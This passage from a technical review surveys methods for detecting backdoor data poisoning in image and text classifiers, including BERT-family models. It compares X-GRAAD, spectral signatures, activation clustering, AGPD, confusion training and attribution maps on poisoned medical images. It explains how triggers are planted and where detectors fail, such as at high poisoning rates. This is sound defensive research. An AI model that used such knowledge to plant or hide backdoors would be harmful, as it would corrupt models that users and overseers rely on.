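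Das and colleagues tested three attacks on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb and on news items from AG News. BadNets inserts rare words into 10% of the training data. RIPPLES also adjusts training so the backdoor survives later training on clean data. LWS replaces words with learned substitutes. The table shows the highest attack success rate after the defence on any of the three datasets.

| Model | BadNets | RIPPLES | LWS |
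|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 9.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| ALBERT | 6.0% | 1.3% | 20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 1.8% | 23.8% | 26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 48.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

X-GRAAD's results are excellent for BERT but not for every model. The 48.5% for DeBERTa is from AG News, where ONION, an older defence that removes words that make a sentence less fluent, lowered the same attack's success rate to 3.9%. Clean accuracy with X-GRAAD was at least 88% in every test except two with ALBERT, where it was 81.5% and 84.4%.

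X-GRAAD also worked against trigger phrases, because the model relied mainly on one word in each. For "a crimson echo", "crimson" had by far the highest score. Misspelling the most suspicious token lowered the attack success rate on BERT from 100% to 5.8%. In a clean-label test with "cf" as the trigger, the rate fell from 100% to 1.2%.

### From incoming text to training data

X-GRAAD screens incoming text, not training data. To adapt it to training data, a defender would train a classifier on the suspect dataset and then score every text in it. The defender would also need a trusted clean set to choose the threshold. Das and colleagues set aside 20% of each original training set for this, which is 5,000 reviews for IMDb.

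False positives would matter more in a screen that deletes flagged training texts than they do in X-GRAAD. When X-GRAAD wrongly flags an incoming sentence, it misspells one word, and the prediction usually stays the same. The screen would delete about 6,000 clean texts from the 120,000 in the AG News training set. Das and colleagues report attack success and accuracy after the defence, so their main results do not show how many poisoned texts such a screen would catch.

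Counting the flagged words across the dataset could reduce the false positives. If "cf" is the most suspicious word in hundreds of texts and all of them have the same label, it is a much better candidate trigger than a word that stands out once. Chen and Dai combined scores in this way and needed no trusted clean set. At least 90% of the texts they deleted were poisoned. However, their method always picks the most suspicious word, even if there is no backdoor, and it deleted 0.9% to 6.9% of the texts in four clean datasets. It also assumes a single backdoor.

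*SCOUT* (2025) already applies token scores to training data. It trains a probe model, measures how much each token influences the prediction of the target class, and removes suspicious examples. The defender then discards the probe and trains the final model on the remaining data. This adds about 19% to 32% to the time of a single training run.

These methods are for classifiers. For models that generate text, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a backdoored response to the training examples behind it, with nearly 100% precision. But the defender must already have a prompt that activates the backdoor.

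### Deleting a word and testing again

A defender can test a suspicious word by deleting it and running the classifier again. This needs no filler, unlike covering part of an image, because the sentence becomes shorter. *BFClass* (2021) uses this test to clean training data. It identifies likely trigger words with a separate language model, then removes them from the texts and checks whether the predicted label changes.

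Deleting an ordinary word can change the prediction too. In He et al.'s example, "a sometimes tedious film", the word "tedious" is the only evidence of a negative opinion. When they deleted the three highest-scoring words from every SST-2 review, the success rate of a rare-word attack fell from 100% to 36.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points. Small gradients are a warning sign because a backdoored model is very confident about triggered text. Deleting words only when their gradients were small limited the accuracy loss to 1 point but left attack success at 60.4%.

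A screener can repeat the deletion test across the dataset. Deleting a trigger such as "cf" should change the prediction for most texts that contain it, regardless of their other words, whereas the prediction may survive the deletion of a word like "tedious" because other negative words often surround it. Memorisation could weaken the test, as it could with repaired images.

Some triggers are sentence structures or writing styles, so there is no word to delete. HiddenKiller, an attack described in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), paraphrases each text into a rare structure made up of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "The film charmed me" might become "when I watched it, the film charmed me". Another attack, StyleBkd, rewrites texts in the style of poetry or the Bible. The individual words vary from one poisoned text to the next, so a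 high score for one word or a count of flagged words may not reveal the trigger.

The method from He and colleagues lowered the success rate of a syntactic attack on SST-2 only from 95.5% to 94.1%. They blame poor paraphrases, which can change a text's meaning so much that the "wrong" prediction is reasonable. Poor paraphrases explain only a small part of the failure on SST-2, because a model without a backdoor still classified 82.2% of the paraphrased texts correctly. Das and colleagues did not test X-GRAAD on style or syntax triggers.

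In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), attribution scores concentrated on the trigger when it was the word "cf", but when the trigger was the length of the text, they spread over the region around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor. A defender who suspects such a trigger could count how often each text length or sentence structure occurs with each label, but would first have to guess what kind of trigger to look for.

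## Screening by internal activations instead of attribution maps

An attribution map shows where in an input the evidence for a prediction lies. A defender who only wants to know which examples are poisoned doesn't need that location and can instead compare the network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers output for each example. The network may make the same prediction for a mislabelled stop sign and a real speed-limit sign, but it uses different features to do so, so their activations should differ. This could work even when the backdoor trigger is a faint pattern with no particular location. The two standard screens of this kind, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018.

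### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the activations of a class vary most, on the assumption that poisoned examples cause much of that variation. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, picks a class and records the activations of a late layer for every example with that label. Let aᵢ be the list of activations for example i and ā the average list for the class. The defender subtracts ā from each list and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the direction of length 1 along which the rows vary most. The outlier score of example i is

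τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the class average, measured along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, repeats this for every class and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose five images have the label "speed limit" and the layer has only two neurons. One responds to the digits on a sign and the other to a yellow sticker.

| Image | Digits neuron | Sticker neuron | Difference from average | Distance along v | Score |
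|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 6 | 1 | (2, −1) | −2.1 | 4.5 |
| Clean 2 | 4 | 1 | (0, −1) | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Clean 3 | 5 | 2 | (1, 0) | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Clean 4 | 5 | 0 | (1, −2) | −2.1 | 4.5 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 6 | (−4, 4) | 5.7 | 32 |

The average is (4, 2). The squared differences from the average sum to 22 for each neuron, and the products of the two neurons' differences sum to −20, so the activations vary most along v = (−1, 1)/√2, which points from the digits towards the sticker. The poisoned image scores 32, and no clean image scores more than 4.5.

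Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. They added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small coloured mark and a false label. The removal step left at most seven of these images when they had added 500, and as many as 57 when they had added 250. But in the case with 57 left, the network had learned the backdoor poorly, with an attack success rate of 74.2%. After retraining, that rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

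The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With an accurate limit of 250, it would remove 3,750 CIFAR-10 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. This loss is acceptable for retraining, and clean accuracy in the tests stayed at around 92–93%. But a person reviewing the removed images would find at most one poisoned image in fifteen.

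Tran and colleagues also prove that the score works when the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be the largest variance in any direction within either group. If the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score will misplace less than a fraction ε of each group. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart for ε = 5% and about 24σ apart for ε = 1%. The method can succeed with less separation, but rare poison is harder to find because a few images add little to the variation of a whole class, so v may follow something else.

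### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per example. They then use k-means to split each class into two clusters and examine the smaller one. In the example above, the poisoned image would form its own cluster.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of it, while clean classes split more evenly, with 30% to 70% the most uneven split. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes but ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so no threshold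 separates them perfectly.

In the most reliable but slowest test, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean examples should mostly get their training label, and poisoned ones should mostly get the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

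On MNIST with 10% poisoning, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It also worked on a class that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network must distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs to classify them correctly, but does not need to distinguish digits that share a label.

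A reviewer can sometimes find the trigger by summarising the suspicious cluster, although activations do not directly show where it is. A mosaic of the suspicious traffic signs showed stop signs with sticky notes. A list of typical words from the suspicious reviews contained the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. This works best for triggers that a person can recognise when the poisoned examples are side by side.

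### Combining the two scores

In September 2026, Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, combined the two methods into one score:

gᵢ = ½ŝᵢ + ½fᵢ

Here ŝᵢ is the rank of an image's spectral score within its class, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The flag fᵢ is 1 if the image is in the smaller cluster and that cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The 35% limit is meant to stop the method from flagging half of every clean class.

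Tamang tested this on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest radiographs labelled as normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a 3×3 white square near the bottom right corner, and every poisoned image had a false label. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The average attack success rate was at least 91.7% in every poisoned setting.

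| Dataset | Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling on spectral AUROC | True positive rate, clustering | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| | 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| | 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
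| | 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| | 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

The ceiling is the AUROC that would result if every poisoned image outranked every clean image in its own class, and it follows from the class sizes. Every class has a highest-ranked image, even if the class is clean, so ranking within classes pushes some clean images to the top. On PneumoniaMNIST, the measured values are within 0.006 of the ceiling. The fall from 0.986 to 0.894 therefore comes mostly from the ranking, and the spectral score separated the poisoned radiographs almost perfectly.

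Fusion improved on the ranked spectral score in five of the six settings, but Tamang does not claim that it beats clustering alone. Judging by the PneumoniaMNIST figures, it does not appear to. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its true positive rate and the share of clean images it does not flag. At 10% poisoning, clustering flagged no clean radiographs, so its AUROC is 0.998, slightly above the fused score's 0.996.

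Flagging an image only if it is also in the top tenth of its class by spectral score worked less well. In one run with 5% poisoning, clustering caught all 235 poisoned radiographs with no false alarms, while this stricter rule caught 145. That was the most it could catch, because the target class had 1,449 images and the rule can flag only a tenth of them.

On clean data, clustering raised no false alarms in the five PneumoniaMNIST runs or in three of the five CIFAR-10 runs. In the other two, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.5% and 3.0%). Tamang has no confirmed explanation. A defender who ran the screen once could conclude that a clean dataset was poisoned, so the screen would be worth repeating with other seeds to see whether it flags the same images.

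The radiograph results may not hold for hospital images. PneumoniaMNIST shrinks each radiograph to 28×28 pixels, so the square covers more than 1% of the picture, and it has the maximum pixel brightness. Tamang did not test diffuse triggers, clean-label poisoning or attacks designed to evade these detectors.

### When half of a class is poisoned

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time and both methods failed. Clustering probably failed because of its 35% limit on cluster size. The attacker moved 5,000 images into a class that already had 5,000, so even if k-means separated them correctly, each cluster would hold half of the class and exceed the limit. The screen flagged no image in any class, but nobody checked whether the clusters matched the poison.

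Tamang calls the failure of the spectral score unexplained, but the formula suggests a likely reason. Suppose the "speed limit" class has the four clean images from before and four poisoned ones with activations (1, 6), (1, 4), (2, 5) and (0, 5). The average is now (3, 3), halfway between the two groups. Both groups have the same scores: 12.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 12.5. The groups lie on opposite sides of the average, but squaring the distance removes the sign that shows which side an image is on. In general, if the groups' averages are a distance d apart and a share c of the class is poisoned, the clean group's average lies c·d from the overall average and the poisoned group's lies (1 − c)·d from it. These distances are equal when half the class is poisoned.

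*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, uses the distance along v without squaring it. This would keep the two groups apart in the example, but the defender would still have to find out which group is poisoned. The sign of v is arbitrary, so high values can belong to clean examples in one class and poisoned examples in another.

Other tests also suggest that clustering depends more on the poisoned share of a class than on the poisoned share of the dataset. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran both methods on CIFAR-10 in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. In ten attacks with a single target class, clustering caught no poisoned images. When they spread the same number of poisoned images over five target classes, so that about a sixth of each class was poisoned, clustering caught 87% on average. Spectral signatures caught at most 30% in the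 first case and 20% on average in the second, so that method must have had other problems as well.

A defender can check for the extreme case by counting the images in each class. In Tamang's failed test, the target class had 10,000 images and the other nine had about 4,400 each, which would look odd in a dataset whose classes are supposed to be the same size.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

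All of these attacks use false labels. Anders and colleagues tested spectral signatures on both false and correct labels, using two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In the backdoor version, they put a 3×3 grey patch on 10% of all images and relabeled them "airplane". In the shortcut version, they put the same patch on 25% of the airplanes and kept the labels unchanged. Spectral signatures had an AUROC of 1.0 for the backdoor and only just above 0.5 for the shortcut.

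The perfect score is hard to reconcile with Tamang's 0.545. If the patched images came evenly from all classes, they made up about half of the airplane class, where the squared score should work poorly. Ranking within classes explains part of the gap, since it capped Tamang's AUROC at 0.778. The networks also differed, and the one Anders and colleagues trained on the backdoor version classified only 46.6% of validation images correctly. Their result shows that spectral signatures can find a backdoor at this poisoning rate, but not that they do so reliably.

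The result for the shortcut is easier to explain. As with the coloured digits, the network has to rely on the artefact only when the label is false. The activations of a truck labelled "airplane" are therefore far from those of real airplanes. An airplane with a patch still has wings and a fuselage, so its activations stay within the normal variation among airplanes. In the two-neuron example, a real speed-limit sign with a sticker might have activations of (5, 2), the same as Clean 3. As Anders and colleagues point out, spectral signatures detect images that are unusual for their class, not the artefact itself.

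Attribution maps could help here, because an image can be ordinary for its class and still have an unusual map. If the network gives the patch even moderate relevance, the maps of the patched airplanes share a bright spot that the other maps lack. SpRAy looks for this kind of shared pattern, and it separated the coloured digits from the white ones in six of ten tests. But Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on the CIFAR-10 shortcut, so there is no direct comparison. If the network ignored the patch, the maps would not show it either.

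Clean-label attacks resemble the shortcut version, which suggests that the same holds for them, but Anders and colleagues did not test one. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provides some support. It tried spectral signatures on a class with 100 poisoned images whose labels looked correct. For most pairs of source and target class, the 135 flagged images included none of the 100, although random flagging would have found about 15. However, attribution maps might not have helped against this attack either, because its training images do not show the trigger.

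### Activation gradients

AGPD, a method by Yuan and colleagues, compares gradients instead of activations. For each training image, it computes the channel weights αₖ from Grad-CAM, which are averaged derivatives of the score for the image's label, but it doesn't use them to produce an attribution map.

AGPD treats the weights of each image as a vector and measures its angle to the vector of a known clean image from the same class. In a clean class, the vectors point in similar directions. In the target class they spread out more, because the network reaches the label from real features in some images and from the trigger in others. AGPD picks out the classes with an unusually wide spread, then finds the image whose vector is furthest from the clean reference. Every other image in the class gets a closeness score:

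s = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref))

where θ_ref is the angle to the reference and θ_far the angle to the furthest vector. Suppose the furthest vector is at 90° to the reference. An image at 10° from the reference and 80° from the furthest vector scores 0.98, while one at 85° and 5° scores 0.004. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05, then recalculates the angles and repeats.

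Yuan and colleagues compared AGPD with eight other detectors, including Cognitive Distillation and SCAn, an activation-based method that looks for a mixture of two groups within a class. The table shows averages over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Poisoned images detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 10.7% | 2.6% |
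| SCAn | 72.8% | 0.6% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 76.8% | 32.2% |
| AGPD | 96.7% | 0.2% |

The poisoning rates were 10% for false labels and 5% for clean labels, so about half of the target class was poisoned in most of the attacks. This put the first two methods at a disadvantage. AGPD also had ten known clean images per class, though with only one per class it still caught over 90% of the poisoned images in many of the attacks.

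Two of the attacks were clean-label. AGPD caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned images in both, while SCAn caught 99.5% in one and none in the other. Cognitive Distillation caught 85.9% and 99.4%, but in the first case it also flagged 21.3% of the clean images. Attribution may therefore work better than the simplest activation screens on clean-label poisoning, but it did not outperform AGPD in these tests.

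### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues object that all these methods depend on poisoned and clean samples separating on their own, which may never happen. The separation can be weak when poison is rare, and some attackers deliberately suppress it. In confusion training, the defender trains a network to force the two groups apart.

The defender trains a network on ordinary batches from the suspect dataset mixed with batches of trusted clean images that have random labels. The random batches get a much larger weight, which prevents the network from associating ordinary features with classes, such as wings with "airplane", so it cannot learn to classify clean images. But the random batches contain no triggers, so the network still learns to associate the trigger with the target class. After training, it misclassifies most clean images but predicts the given label for most poisoned ones. The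 defender flags the images whose given label the network predicts.

With ten classes, random guessing would match about a tenth of the clean labels, so one match does not prove that an image is poisoned. Qi and colleagues tested the method on 14 attacks and four datasets, one of malware features instead of images, and report better results than 14 other defences. The method needs the trusted clean set and, unlike a heatmap, does not show a reviewer what the trigger is.

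### A screen that returns an image of the trigger

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes a screen that needs no clean set and produces a picture of the trigger. It begins with networks of only one or two convolutional layers, which are too simple to recognise objects well but can memorise a simple pattern. The images they classify most confidently are therefore likely to be poisoned, and the method takes the top 20 in each class.

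It then uses gradient saliency to find the pixels that most influence the prediction for these 20 images. Among those, it keeps the pixels that vary least across the images, because a trigger such as a white sticker looks the same in every poisoned image while the road behind it changes. The method uses the remaining pixels as a mask and takes their colours from the average of the 20 images. It pastes the resulting pattern onto images from other classes and discards it if the predictions rarely change. For each pattern that passes, it trains a small classifier to search the whole training set for further copies. The method combines an attribution map with a paste test like SentiNet's, but it extracts one trigger per class instead of one region per image.

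The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with six fixed triggers. In the all-to-all attacks, every class is a target. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

| Attack and dataset | Variance-based defence | SCAn | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class, opaque trigger, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
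| One target class, opaque trigger, Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| All-to-all, opaque trigger, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0% | 84.9% |
| All-to-all, opaque trigger, Tiny ImageNet | 66.5% | 0% | 33.9% |
| All-to-all, trigger at 10% opacity, CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 0% | 70.7% |
| All-to-all, trigger at 10% opacity, Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

AGPD did much worse here than in Yuan and colleagues' own tests. Its F1 was 0% on Tiny ImageNet when the trigger was a cartoon cat that covered the whole image. The variance-based defence scored 99.98% on that trigger, so it is not limited to small patches. But it requires the trigger to look the same and stay in the same place in every image, because otherwise the trigger's pixels would vary as much as the rest.

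When the researchers blended a white 3×3 square into images at 50% opacity, the extracted picture had roughly the right shape and position but the wrong colour. A reviewer can still use it to outline the suspicious pixels in every flagged image and see what they have in common.

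## Attribution maps on poisoned clinical images

Checking the label of a chest radiograph may take a radiologist, whereas anyone can spot a mislabeled stop sign. A heatmap that highlights a suspicious spot could save some of the radiologist's time. Clinical images also seem well suited to attribution maps because hospitals take them from standard angles, often against a plain background, so a foreign object should stand out. But hospitals also add their own marks to the images, and a model can learn to rely on those too.

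Tamang reported detection rates for an activation-based screen of downscaled radiographs, but most research on heatmaps of poisoned clinical images does not include them. It tests whether a map can reveal a trigger, usually in a few test images, and does not measure how many poisoned training images a screen would catch.

### Black pixels on chest radiographs

Nwadike and colleagues used 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. Each image is labeled for 14 diseases and can show several or none. The researchers poisoned 40% of the training images by adding one black pixel or a black square of up to 4×4 pixels and changing the labels to show only the target disease. They then trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, four times with different random seeds.

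Because each image can have several labels, the attack success rate needs a confidence threshold. Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the target disease a probability at or above this threshold, which is 0.9 in the table. AUROC here measures diagnosis, not the detection of poisoning. It is the probability that the model scores a disease that is present above one that is absent. Each figure is the highest value from any training epoch of a run, averaged over the four runs.

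| Trigger | Attack success | AUROC on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 26.8% | 0.846 |
| 1 pixel | 100% | 0.824 |
| 2×2 pixels | 100% | 0.824 |
| 3×3 pixels | 99.8% | 0.851 |
| 4×4 pixels | 99.7% | 0.850 |

The clean AUROC stayed within about 0.02 of the control, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. A low threshold inflates the attack's success rate. At a threshold of 0.6, the control had a "success rate" of 57.4% without any attack. Using the best epoch also inflates it. In its worst epoch, a 3×3 trigger in the centre of the image succeeded only 67.4% of the time at the 0.9 threshold.

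A poisoning rate of 40% is very high, and a defender could notice it without a heatmap because at least two in five training images would be labeled with the same disease and no other. A backdoor planted with far fewer images might be weaker and leave a fainter trace in the maps.

Nwadike and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on one example radiograph, with and without the trigger, after 1, 4 and 12 epochs of training. At the last convolutional layer, the map of the clean image was brightest over the centre of the lungs. Adding the trigger moved the bright area towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. At a middle layer, the map located the trigger more precisely, although the map of the clean image also had some stray bright areas. The two layers had feature maps of the same size, so a finer grid cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a few black pixels are a simple feature,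 which earlier layers represent better.

The trigger was easier to see in the middle layer's attribution maps after 1 and 4 epochs of training than after 12, a difference the researchers link to overfitting. If this holds for other images, screeners might find triggers more easily by computing the maps early in training.

But these illustrate a single example, and Nwadike and colleagues did not measure a detection rate or a false positive rate. Their comparison also requires a clean copy of the same radiograph, which a defender would not have. Without it, a reviewer would see only a bright area over the breastbone and have to judge whether that was odd.

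### Three triggers in brain scans and skin photographs

More recently, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) compared several triggers and several kinds of attribution map in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned two datasets, one of slices from brain MRI scans and one of photographs from ISIC, the archive that also contains the band-aid pictures. In the MRI slices, one trigger made the black background around the head imperceptibly brighter, and another slightly distorted the whole picture. The poisoned slices showed no tumour but had the label "tumour". In the photographs, the trigger was a pen mark on the skin, and all the poisoned photographs had the label "malignant".

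The researchers give the poisoning rate as 10%. For the skin photographs, that is 10% of the malignant class (335 of 3,350 images) and 5% of the whole dataset.

They trained a ResNet-50 network on each dataset and computed gradient saliency, Input×Gradient and Guided Grad-CAM maps. Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer one from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that passes only positive signals back through the network.

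| Trigger | Attack success | Gradient saliency | Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter background, brain | 100% | Revealed | Missed | Missed |
| Distortion, brain | 96% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pen marks, skin | 96% | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

The entries for the background and the pen marks summarise what the researchers saw in their heatmaps. Those for the distortion rely on a numerical test whose results were too noisy to interpret. The researchers suggest that the distortion affects the same pixels as the real anatomy, so the evidence for the two overlaps.

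Input×Gradient probably missed the background because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and the background pixels are very dark. Suppose a scan has 30,000 background pixels, which the trigger raises from 0 to 1, and 20,000 tissue pixels with a brightness of about 100. The score has a derivative of 0.01 at each background pixel and either 0.0005 or −0.0005 at each tissue pixel. The background then adds 300 to the score, while the tissue adds almost nothing because its contributions cancel out. In a saliency map, each background pixel is 20 times as bright as a tissue pixel. In an Input×Gradient map, each background pixel has a value of 0.01 and each tissue pixel a value of 0.05 in magnitude, so the tissue looks more important. Summing the values over each region would show that the background contributes more, but a person looking at the heatmap sees individual pixels.

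Gradient saliency has the opposite weakness. When Nikulins and colleagues computed a saliency map for a scan with a real tumour and no trigger, the background was also partly bright. They take this as a sign that the model checks the background for the trigger in every scan. That would help in finding out whether the model has a backdoor, but it is less useful for screening, where the maps of clean and poisoned scans have to differ.

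The background trigger is also fragile. Many training programs rescale pixel values before training, which can erase the trigger, so the researchers skipped that step.

### Is the background trigger the easiest to detect?

Nikulins and colleagues conclude from deletion and insertion curves that attribution methods detect the background trigger more easily than the other two triggers. This is hard to reconcile with their heatmaps, where two of the three methods missed the background trigger and all three revealed the pen marks.

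A deletion curve shows the model's confidence as pixels are replaced with a filler, 250 at a time from highest attribution to lowest, until all 50,176 have been replaced. For an insertion curve, the image starts as all filler and the pixels are restored in the same order. If a map ranks the pixels well, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

For the background trigger, the saliency map's deletion curve fell late and its insertion curve rose gradually. The researchers explain that the trigger covers the whole background, so whatever remains of it can still activate the backdoor. Their explanation is plausible, but a map that ranked the pixels badly could produce the same curves.

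The curves are also difficult to compare between triggers because the filler differed. The researchers used black for the background trigger, noise for the distortion and white for the pen marks, which they found gave the best results. However, the skin model classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so replacing enough pixels with white would bring back the prediction that deletion was meant to remove.

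Each curve is an average over 25 test images, all with a trigger. Even if a map had revealed the trigger in all 25, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The researchers did not count how many images had their trigger revealed, and they could not measure false alarms because no image was free of a trigger.

The most convincing version of the claim is a narrower one, that gradient saliency gave more stable curves than the other two methods and revealed the background trigger in the heatmap. A defender who did not know the trigger and picked one of the three methods would still be more likely to detect the pen marks than the background trigger.

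### Using triggers to grade explanations

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, instead used backdoors to find out which attribution methods work best on medical images. This is hard to test because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on. After a successful backdoor attack, however, researchers know that the trigger caused the prediction, so they can check whether a map highlights it.

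The experiments used 21,165 chest radiographs in four classes: normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia. Each of the 11 attacks poisoned 10% of the training images. Eight used static triggers, which were grey squares or circles in a corner, in the centre or at a random position. The other three used dynamic triggers, whose pattern, shape and position varied from image to image. Every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and average clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%.

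The researchers graded each map by its intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. If a 20×20-pixel trigger lies entirely inside a highlighted box of 40×40 pixels, the shared area is 400 pixels and the total is 1,600, so the score is 0.25. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each attack.

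| Method | Static triggers, average | Lowest | Highest | Dynamic triggers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Ablation | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

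LIME switches segments of the image on and off to find which matter most, and ablation removes or alters features and records the effect. Guided backpropagation had the best average score, but no method was best in every test. LIME scored 0.71 for a small square in the centre and almost 0 for a circle at a random position.

Grad-CAM did worst on average, which matters because SentiNet and Februus both use it to find the trigger. Its coarse grid probably isn't the only reason, because it scored 0.18 even on the largest dynamic triggers (60×60 pixels).

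Guided backpropagation may have outperformed the other methods partly because the test used small patches, which have sharp edges. Sun and colleagues suggest that guided methods concentrate on contours. A uniformly brighter background has few edges, which may be why Guided Grad-CAM missed it in the brain scans.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the highlighted pixels with those from the clean image and checked whether the original prediction returned. For dynamic triggers, it returned in about 90% of cases with gradient saliency, 87% with guided backpropagation and 19% with Grad-CAM. A restored prediction may not always show that the map highlighted the trigger, since the original prediction also returned 81% of the time for the randomly placed circle that LIME almost entirely missed.

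A defender could not use either test, because one requires knowing where the trigger is and the other requires a clean copy of the image. The results are still useful for choosing a method to try. The researchers graded only maps of images with triggers, so the results do not include a false positive rate. Sun and colleagues note that all these triggers were synthetic and that no clinicians took part.

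They added two examples of a real artefact, the marks that static electricity leaves on radiographic film. LIME was the best method when the marks were severe and Guided Grad-CAM when they were mild, so the best method could depend on severity even for one kind of artefact.

### Marks and preprocessing that nobody planted

In clinical data, a heatmap that clearly highlights a strange object is often a false alarm for poisoning. Nikulins and colleagues found rulers, pen marks, pieces of cloth, date stamps and black borders in the ISIC photographs. Their attack used the existing pen marks. Of the 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 showed benign lesions and 41 malignant ones, and the researchers relabeled only the benign ones as malignant. In the original data, a network could have learned the opposite rule, that a pen mark means a harmless lesion. A heatmap might highlight the mark whichever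 rule the network learned.

Radiographs contain similar cues. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases. One network sometimes based its pneumonia predictions on the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side. Other networks based their COVID-19 predictions on these letters or on the brightness at the edges of the image.

A shortcut can also come from a model that the defender downloads. PubMedCLIP is an encoder pretrained on a very large collection of medical images. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used it to distinguish COVID-19 from other cases. They combined 2,597 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a GitHub collection compiled from many sources.

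The classifier had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every institute radiograph correctly but diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who did not have it. To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why an encoder treats two images as similar. BiLRP attributes the similarity to pairs of features, one from each image. In two example pairs of COVID-19 radiographs, the similarity came from text-like annotations in both images.

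A defender who builds a screening model on such an encoder may find text highlighted in the heatmaps of clean images. Removing images from the suspect dataset would not correct the encoder, because it learned to respond to text before the defender used it on that dataset.

### When preprocessing changes every image

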